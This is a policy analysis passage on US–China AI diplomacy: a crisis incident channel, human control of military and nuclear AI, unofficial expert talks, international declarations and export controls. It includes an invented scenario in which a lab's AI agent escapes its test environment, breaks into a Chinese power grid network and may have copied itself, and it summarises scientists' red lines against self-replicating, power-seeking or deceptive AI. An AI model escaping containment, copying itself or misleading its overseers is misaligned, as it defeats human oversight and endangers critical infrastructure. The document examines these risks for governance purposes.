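Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel without waiting for it to improve, because setup will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Their case is persuasive up to a point. An office with incomplete information could at least receive questions from the other side and call the laboratories, but it would miss any accident that a company chose to hide.

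### An invented case, hour by hour

Alder is an imaginary laboratory in California. During a long test, one of its AI agents gets out of the test environment and enters the network of a power company in Jiangsu, on China's east coast. Nobody at Alder intended this. In this scenario, the channel exists and both offices have staff on duty.

| Hour | What happens | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
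|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the power company's network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Staff in Jiangsu find an unknown program copying files about substations, and disconnect the affected computers | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | The power company reports to its regulator and the police, within the one-hour limit | Nothing | An intruder working through American servers has taken files about the grid |
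| 6 | An Alder engineer notices the agent's outside connections and stops it | Nothing | The same; other power companies are searching their networks |
| 9 | Alder telephones CAISI of its own accord | An American agent has entered a Chinese network | The same |
| 12 | The American office sends a warning | The target was a power company | The intruder may have been a runaway agent |

From hour 3 to hour 12, Beijing has evidence of an intrusion but no explanation. The intruder came from American servers, showed interest in the electricity grid and demanded no ransom. A foreign military preparing to cut the power might behave the same way. Officials could order power companies to shut off remote access, accuse Washington in public, or start preparing a response in kind, and Washington would not understand why.

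The experts' thresholds lead to different results for the same event. Triolo's trigger applies from hour 0. Chan's may never apply, because no one loses electricity. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, officials would have to debate whether copied files endanger anyone.

In its message at hour 12, the United States reports that a private company's AI agent entered the network without authorisation, and that the company stopped it at hour 6. The message includes the time of entry, the account the agent used and the names of the files it copied. The United States adds that Alder is still checking whether the agent left copies of itself elsewhere, and promises an update in four hours.

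Chinese technicians can compare these details with their own logs. A match shows that the Americans hold the agent's records. It doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an intelligence service could support a cover story with accurate logs. But the officials in Beijing now have a reason to wait, and other power companies know which account and files to look for. They can also check the next update against what they find.

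Without the channel, an American official would have to look for the right person through an embassy. If Washington requested a call on the defence line at hour 12, the call would take place at hour 60, after the 48 hours' notice.

The quickest improvement would be for Beijing to ask at hour 4 whether Washington knew anything about the intrusion. American officials could then call the few laboratories that run such agents. Alder would check its logs, and the two offices might have an explanation by hour 7. But according to Freeman's account of how Chinese officials handle a crisis, that early question is the least likely message, because somebody would need permission to ask it.

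This also depends on Alder's telephone call. If the company had told no one, California's law might have allowed it 15 days to report, and the federal government, unaware of the incident, would have denied it when China asked. The problem would be worse in one respect if the countries were reversed. If a Chinese AI agent entered an American power company's systems, the Chinese office might learn the facts sooner than its American counterpart did in Alder's case but still lack permission to send them.

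### How a warning could do harm

Suppose that a copy of Alder's agent survives and enters a second Chinese power company at hour 20. If the message at hour 12 had said that the danger was over, Beijing would have reason to think that Washington had lied to gain time, and would be in a more dangerous position than if it had received no message. The American office avoided this by admitting that Alder was still checking for copies. A correction can do much less damage to trust when the early message separated what the sender had confirmed from what it hadn't than when that message sounded certain.

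A false alarm can do physical damage. If the office warned that an agent had reached a grid's control systems when the agent had only read a public website, an operator might shut down equipment as a precaution and cause a blackout.

Something similar nearly happened in the spring of 2026, with no hotline involved. A US military analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) and Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* both recount the case from CNN's reporting. According to Global Times, aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

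A warning drafted by a chatbot from confusing logs could contain the same sort of error, and it would carry a government's authority. Having a person check each message against a second source would catch many such mistakes, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the channel worth having. Asking Beijing about the ship's cargo might have exposed the error sooner, but it would also have revealed what the Americans were watching. Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence out of the channel anyway.

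A government could also lie by describing a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. This excuse would become more believable as real accidents became more common. Checkable details make such a lie harder to sustain, though not impossible, because a false account has to be consistent and match the victim's logs. A single exposed lie would also cast doubt on every later warning, including true ones.

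The channel may even make silence more dangerous. Before it existed, Beijing would not have expected a message at hour 5 of the Alder case, so it would have drawn no conclusion from silence. Once the two governments have promised to warn each other, officials may read the same silence as a sign of guilt, although the Americans are silent only because no one has told them. The offices could reduce this risk by agreeing to answer any query within an hour, even if only to say that they do not know yet.

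## What have the two countries agreed about AI in military and nuclear decisions?

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated publicly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised to be prudent in developing military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, only the American side reported a broader promise that a human must take part in any major military action. None of these promises is legally binding, and neither government has explained how the other could check that it is keeping them.

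### The Lima statement

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the US election, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese readout, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has almost the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

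The White House added that the leaders wanted to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits this sentence, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day, includes it. Both promises are therefore shared commitments, though the one on prudence is so vague that it would be hard to show either country had broken it.

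Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made the nuclear statement before. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He saw a danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything on either subject, and said "you need to start somewhere". A reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a document on military AI in Seoul and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan replied only that the two sides now had an agreement they did not have a year earlier.

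The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in the paragraph on AI in both readouts. Read literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic device that launched missiles when it lost contact with the capital. But it covers only one step in a nuclear strike, the decision to use the weapons, and leaves out at least three others:

- Warning. Software could tell a president that missiles were on their way, with only minutes to respond. The president would still decide, but on evidence that nobody had time to check.
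- Targeting. Software could draw up the list of targets and the options from which a leader chooses.
- Delivery. An uncrewed submarine or aircraft could carry a warhead and find its own way to the target once a human had given the order.

One could argue that "control" means more than approval, because a leader who cannot check a warning does not really control the decision. Neither government has said whether it accepts that reading. The United States had already promised more on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, which covers at least part of the warning and launch process.

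Sullivan said he had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry the Lima statement forward. The administration does not appear to have renounced it, but the AI clauses of the September 2026 lists do not repeat it. In 2025, a year after Lima, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

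In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The points of the declaration listed in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* do not include AI in nuclear decisions. The new dialogue would still be a natural place to extend the Lima sentence to warning systems. China has always rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals, but rules about warning systems would not require it to give up any weapons.

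### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Trump–Xi meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways:

1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
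2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. No "major military operation" should be launched "without a human being involved".

These promises are quite different. The first covers every military decision, however small. The second covers an entire action, but only if it is major. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so it would still allow AI to run everything that followed.

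No text settles which one the presidents meant. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, as Global Times summarised it, repeats Xi's general principle that AI must stay under human control but does not mention military action.

Chinese officials may have left out the military promise because they remembered the conversation differently or did not want to publish a commitment that binds their army. Trump's summary, in The Korea Times, was less specific than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Until China confirms the understanding, it remains an American report of a conversation rather than a shared commitment.

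If the understanding is genuine, it would cover nuclear strikes, since they are major military operations. The Trump administration would then have endorsed the principle of the Lima statement in weaker words, with a human "involved" instead of in control.

### "Major" and "involved" in four cases

TechRadar pointed out that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. Four cases show why these decisions matter.

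Automatic missile defence has to work faster than people can. If a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 20 km away, travelling at about the speed of sound, the crew has roughly a minute to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody can approve each interception, so the crew switches the system to automatic and watches it. The first of Bessent's wordings might forbid this, which neither navy would accept. The other two allow it, because stopping a missile is not a major action. But if the system misidentified a Chinese patrol aircraft as a missile and killed its crew, the consequences could be very serious even though nobody had launched an operation.

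Sending a swarm of 300 drones against a naval base is plainly a major action. In Ukraine, one small attack drone typically takes three to six people to operate, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, the swarm would need 900 to 1,800 people if humans flew the drones. With software, one commander could order the attack and let the drones divide the targets among themselves. The commander would certainly be involved, but could not call the drones back if jamming cut the radio link and a hospital ship then entered the harbour. Xi's phrase, "under human control", would therefore be harder to satisfy here than Bessent's "involved".

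The third case is a list of targets that software compiles and an officer approves. If the list has 400 entries and the officer spends ten seconds on each, a human approves every strike in 67 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to look at a picture and a location. Each strike may be minor, but 400 of them amount to a campaign. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations. CSIS would treat the targeting software as an autonomous weapon, subject to the rules for weapons. Even close allies have no common standard for such decisions. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, found three different policy formulas in use among Australia's coalition partners.

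The word "military" is also a problem in cyberattacks. An officer might tell an AI agent to disrupt the computers that run an enemy's railways. The agent would decide which networks to enter, and it might disable a hospital that shares a supplier with the railway. A human would have launched the attack, but would not have chosen the hospital or expected the damage. If an intelligence agency or a contractor ran the same agent, its government could say that no military action had taken place. The victim might not know which country was responsible, so it could not tell whether anyone had broken the promise.

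If giving the first order counts as involvement, a human is "involved" in all four cases. The understanding would then prohibit only a system that starts a major operation by itself, for example by retaliating automatically against a suspected attack. That is still worth prohibiting, because a false alarm could otherwise start a war before anyone had checked it. But neither military would have to change much of what it does today.

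### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. Designers of such weapons must allow users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Department of Defense summary.

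The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon either. The commentary argued that the important human judgment comes earlier, when somebody authorises the use of force before a weapon is launched. It said the Pentagon wants this freedom because American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. In other words, the United States expects to need weapons that work without human contact mainly for a war with China.

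The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes two exceptions that matter for the four cases. It exempts human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. It also excludes cyber weapons, so the American rule that comes closest to defining human involvement would not apply to the cyberattack.

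On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. CSIS noted that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them.

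A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes that language, a future defence secretary could not remove the requirement by rewriting a directive.

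US military guidance points towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the new text envisions a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, but a promise that humans will always be involved must also cover future systems.

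On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services. It will be the twelfth combatant command, led by a four-star officer, and the first new one since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). CSIS reported that the Pentagon group then in charge of autonomous warfare started with a budget of $225 million in 2025, and that the 2027 request was roughly $54 billion.

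Plans for the command went ahead after Shenzhen. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo dated 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. The Pentagon wants to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and the part Vincent quoted does not mention human control. This is consistent with the Shenzhen understanding, since a human can order the launch of any number of drones, but it makes the questions about swarms more urgent.

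### China's position and its army's plans

On paper, China's public position is firmer than the American one. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said all countries should ensure that "relevant weapon systems always remain under human control", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li also urged them to stop pursuing absolute military advantage. China had made much the same points in a position paper on military AI that it submitted to UN weapons talks in December 2021.

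A second Chinese paper, from 2022, shows how little this may exclude. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a weapon was unacceptable only if it had several features at once, including that it kills, operates without any human control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once started. Almost any real weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition. By that standard, the missile defence and the target list would be acceptable, and so would the swarm if its commander had some way to recall it.

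Li also said China would continue what it calls the "intelligentization" of its armed forces while avoiding an arms race. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries do. That goal is hard to combine with careful human review, because a commander who stops to check the AI loses some of that speed. The Americans have the same problem, since AI will also increase the tempo of their operations, according to their new doctrine.

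Outsiders know much more about American policy than about Chinese policy. The Pentagon publishes its directive, senators argue about it in public, and reporters obtain unreleased doctrine. China does not appear to have published a comparable rule for its officers on when a human must decide. It may have internal rules stricter than the American ones, but the United States cannot rely on them without seeing them.

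The two countries do not have a common vocabulary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found the same disagreement over the definition in the American debate. A shared list of examples, such as the four cases above, might be easier to negotiate than a definition.

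### Positions at the REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to agree on principles for armed forces. Each summit produced a document that states could endorse, without legal force:

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
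| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

The table lists the three summits separately, as RSIS does. Only 35 of the 85 states present in A Coruña signed the joint declaration on the day, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). It set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. Signatories were to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", and signing would have required very little of the United States or China.

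Some of the reasons had little to do with AI. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, thought that Washington wanted to keep its lead and its freedom to deploy AI. Jin wrote that Beijing refused because it found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in the Western advantage. A Chinese newspaper would probably treat Beijing's motives more kindly than Washington's, but Jin also gave a reason that applies to both countries: neither could verify that the other was keeping the rules.

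Both governments claim to support human responsibility for weapons. The refusals do not show otherwise, but they suggest that both would rather make such promises in their own words. An independent commission set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the 2026 document left out this recommendation. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, because nuclear powers do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. The Lima sentence avoided that objection because it imposed no conditions and only two countries had to agree on it.

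### Military talks in 2026

The two armed forces hold their own talks, which grew more frequent in the autumn. General Yang Zhibin, who heads the Chinese command responsible for the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the top US commander in the Indo-Pacific, in Canada in September. The Korea Times reported that the meeting was part of a resumption of talks between senior commanders after a two-year freeze. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and prevention. From 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, naval and air officers met in Shanghai to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

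The newspaper's account of these meetings does not mention AI. The Pentagon and the Chinese military may have discussed it privately, but the published descriptions are about encounters between ships and aircraft and the communication lines that China did not answer in earlier crises. The text of the unfinished memorandum on preventing accidents is not public.

AI already affects these subjects. The safety talks in Shanghai included discussions between "operators", the people who handle ships and aircraft in close encounters. As both navies add uncrewed craft, more encounters will involve a machine whose operator is far away or out of contact. A Chinese captain who radios an American drone boat to change course needs to know whether anyone will hear the message, and what the boat will do if nobody does. The memorandum could settle these questions without defining an autonomous weapon, for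 example by requiring each side to say how its uncrewed craft will behave when they lose contact.

Neither set of talks is an obvious place to discuss the wider understanding that Bessent reported. Finance and trade officials lead the AI Dialogue, and neither government has named a military officer among the participants. The military working groups have the right people, but no public instruction to discuss AI. If the presidents want to define "major" and "involved", they will have to tell one of these groups to do it. Defence secretary Hegseth could also raise the subject himself on a visit to China that Washington has reportedly been preparing for months.

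## What have unofficial talks and international meetings added?

In early 2024, Chinese and American experts concluded in private talks that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, months before Presidents Biden and Xi said the same in Lima. This is the best evidence that unofficial talks influence the two governments, though it is not conclusive. International meetings have added a series of general declarations on AI, none of which obliges either country to limit an AI model. China accepted all the main civilian declarations, while the United States refused one and voted against part of another.

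### How Track 2 talks feed official ones

An official who suggests an idea in a negotiation may seem to be offering a concession. Scholars and former officials in unofficial (Track 2) talks can suggest the same idea, hear the objections and report back to their own governments. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former US official who takes part in such talks with China, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and can take up some of the ideas or none. Serving officials also have little time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one problem.

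But participants in unofficial talks cannot make commitments for their governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told an audience in October 2026 that the official dialogue matters because it brings a "green light from the top in China", China Daily reported. Without that approval, Chinese officials may be unable to discuss a subject even if experts have spent years preparing it.

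### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, was leading the American team in early 2025. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, has taken part since the beginning and draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts. Two private foundations funded the talks. The teams usually met in third countries and published nothing for the first few years.

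Several participants described their methods in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Early on, each side wrote memos on how military AI can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful things it produced. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers. A government that believes its rival does not understand them has an excuse to rush out its own systems.

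Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI weapons without saying which country had caused them. In some of the games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, which revealed the dangers that worried it most.

The main public product is a pair of glossaries. Each team defines terms in its own way, drawing on its government's documents where possible, so that readers can compare the definitions. The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States) or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An AI agent that shut down every hospital in a large city would fall far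 short of this threshold, so a promise to report only "catastrophic" incidents under this definition would cover almost no incidents.

The experts have since focused on AI risks. At a round in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary now describes loss of control as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

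The organisers of the unofficial talks wanted to prepare the way for official ones, but nearly five years of these talks had not given officials a common agenda by the time they met in Geneva in May 2024. That meeting went badly, and Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, called it "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

The nuclear principle is a better candidate for a contribution from unofficial talks. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams agreed humans must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said nearly the same in November, and Kahl later told the webinar that the two leaders had "endorsed this principle".

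The timing is consistent with the talks having had an influence, but the idea was not new to Washington. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl was still at the Pentagon, to keep a human in the loop. The principle may therefore have come into the dialogue from the American government before the dialogue passed it on. The talks could still have influenced China by showing Beijing that the Americans were sincere and that the sentence carried no hidden demand. Neither government has said publicly whether they did.

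### The red lines that scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists instead of security experts. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, signed the statements from the Beijing and Venice meetings, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

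The best-known text is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting in March 2024. The signatories wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
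- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or ability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and countries whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to other markets. The signatories also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

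They left the methods for testing a model against each line to later work, and that gap now matters. The line on cyberattacks covers what a model can do, even if it has never done it. In the July 2026 tests, the best American models could usually complete the simulated attack on a company. The simulated company had no defenders, so one can argue that those models had not crossed the line, but that argument is getting weaker.

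There is some evidence that Chinese officials are interested. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in forming policies and regulations. The quotation does not name a policy, and Zhang had helped to found the IDAIS series.

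Later Chinese documents contain similar ideas. The state-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses systems that copy themselves and seek power, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built its testing plan around red lines. However, researchers around the world were discussing the same dangers, so the similar wording is weak evidence that the talks influenced these documents. Neither country has passed a law requiring national registration of large training runs, the proposal that would have changed the most.

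The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on attacks by non-state actors. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's warning that, within a year, non-state actors with very little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of states. Four months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed non-state hackers among the dangers he wanted to discuss with China. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model probably explains this better than the declaration does.

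### Which declarations have both states joined?

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits and at the United Nations. The table covers texts on civilian AI. On military AI, the United States and China both declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, UK, November 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Drafted it | Co-sponsored it |
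| UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Supported it | Drafted it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Joined |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Joined, according to press reports | Joined, according to press reports |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025–26 | Voted against appointing the panel; sent a junior delegation to the dialogue | Voted for the panel; took part in the dialogue |

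The Bletchley summit came closest to the subject of the later government talks, because the states there discussed serious harm from the most capable models. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, lists it among the foundations for direct talks. In 2024, the US and China also backed each other's UN resolutions on AI. The American resolution stressed trustworthy systems, while the Chinese one stressed help for poorer countries.

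RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, described a leaked draft of the summit's statement as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". The United States still refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, so the US objected at least partly to the direction of the text. A year later the same administration accepted a voluntary declaration in New Delhi.

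The UN bodies are the most ambitious of these efforts. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That helps to explain why China's message to developing countries is well received at the UN.

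The 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly has so far approved only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

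### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement for the Shanghai-based body on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed later that month, and membership has reached 38.

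Xi announced in July that the organisation had been established, but it has barely started work. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that when China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said Beijing would now promote the organisation's "physical operation". The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but that date may apply only to Russia.

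WAICO is meant to help its members share technology and experience, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and training, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Its official aims include global governance, but the published summaries mention no tests for dangerous models and no penalties.

Some Western experts are dismissive of WAICO. Speakers at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called it more of an "optics exercise" and noted its lack of Western members. They also said it had few African members, which is odd if ten of the 29 founders were African. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* took it more seriously, arguing that it can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That seems plausible, because a ministry that trains its staff through WAICO and builds its services on free Chinese models will tend to pick up Chinese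 methods of testing and filing.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. There was no realistic chance that it would accept. Washington runs a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals among its partners. Reuters' *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides* described a draft State Department letter warning those partners that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China and may have changed since. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

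The other reason is dislike of international rules. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes Trump telling the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Business Standard printed "robust" instead of "globalist". If "globalist" is right, Trump was rejecting rules made by international bodies more than regulation as such, although he went on to oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI. Either version rules out US membership in a Shanghai body that lists global governance among its aims.

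### Do general texts help?

A state could sign every one of the declarations without changing how its laboratories work. Defenders usually reply that general texts come first because they establish a shared vocabulary. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, argues that arms control does not suit AI yet because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

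The declarations do little to settle vocabulary, though. States agree on wording quickly by choosing terms that each can read in its own way, and translation adds to the ambiguity. The usual Chinese version of "safe, secure and trustworthy" uses *anquan* for "safe" and a word closer to "reliable" for "secure". In September 2026, after three years of summits, Washington and Beijing could not agree on a name for the technology.

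The defence is more convincing for the glossaries, which were meant to record disagreement. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told the Brookings webinar that the experts discussed terms such as "meaningful human control" partly to learn why the two sides define them differently. Xiao said that a glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged the experts. Those governments took ten years to finish it and published it in 2022.

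The AI glossaries have no official standing, and the American authors expect official policy to replace their definitions. But officials can't use the incident channel reliably without agreed meanings for "incident" and "loss of control", and negotiators could start from the two existing sets of definitions.

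## What stands in the way of deeper commitments?

Neither government could check most of the promises that a deeper agreement would contain. This is a harder problem than the fight over chips or the American accusations of copying, which get most of the attention but have not ended the US–China talks on AI. Both governments also reject a general slowdown, so their negotiators have little reason to discuss the limits that would need checking.

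### The rule on rented chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but a Chinese laboratory could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was a service the export rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule it issued on 16 November 2026 closes most of that loophole.

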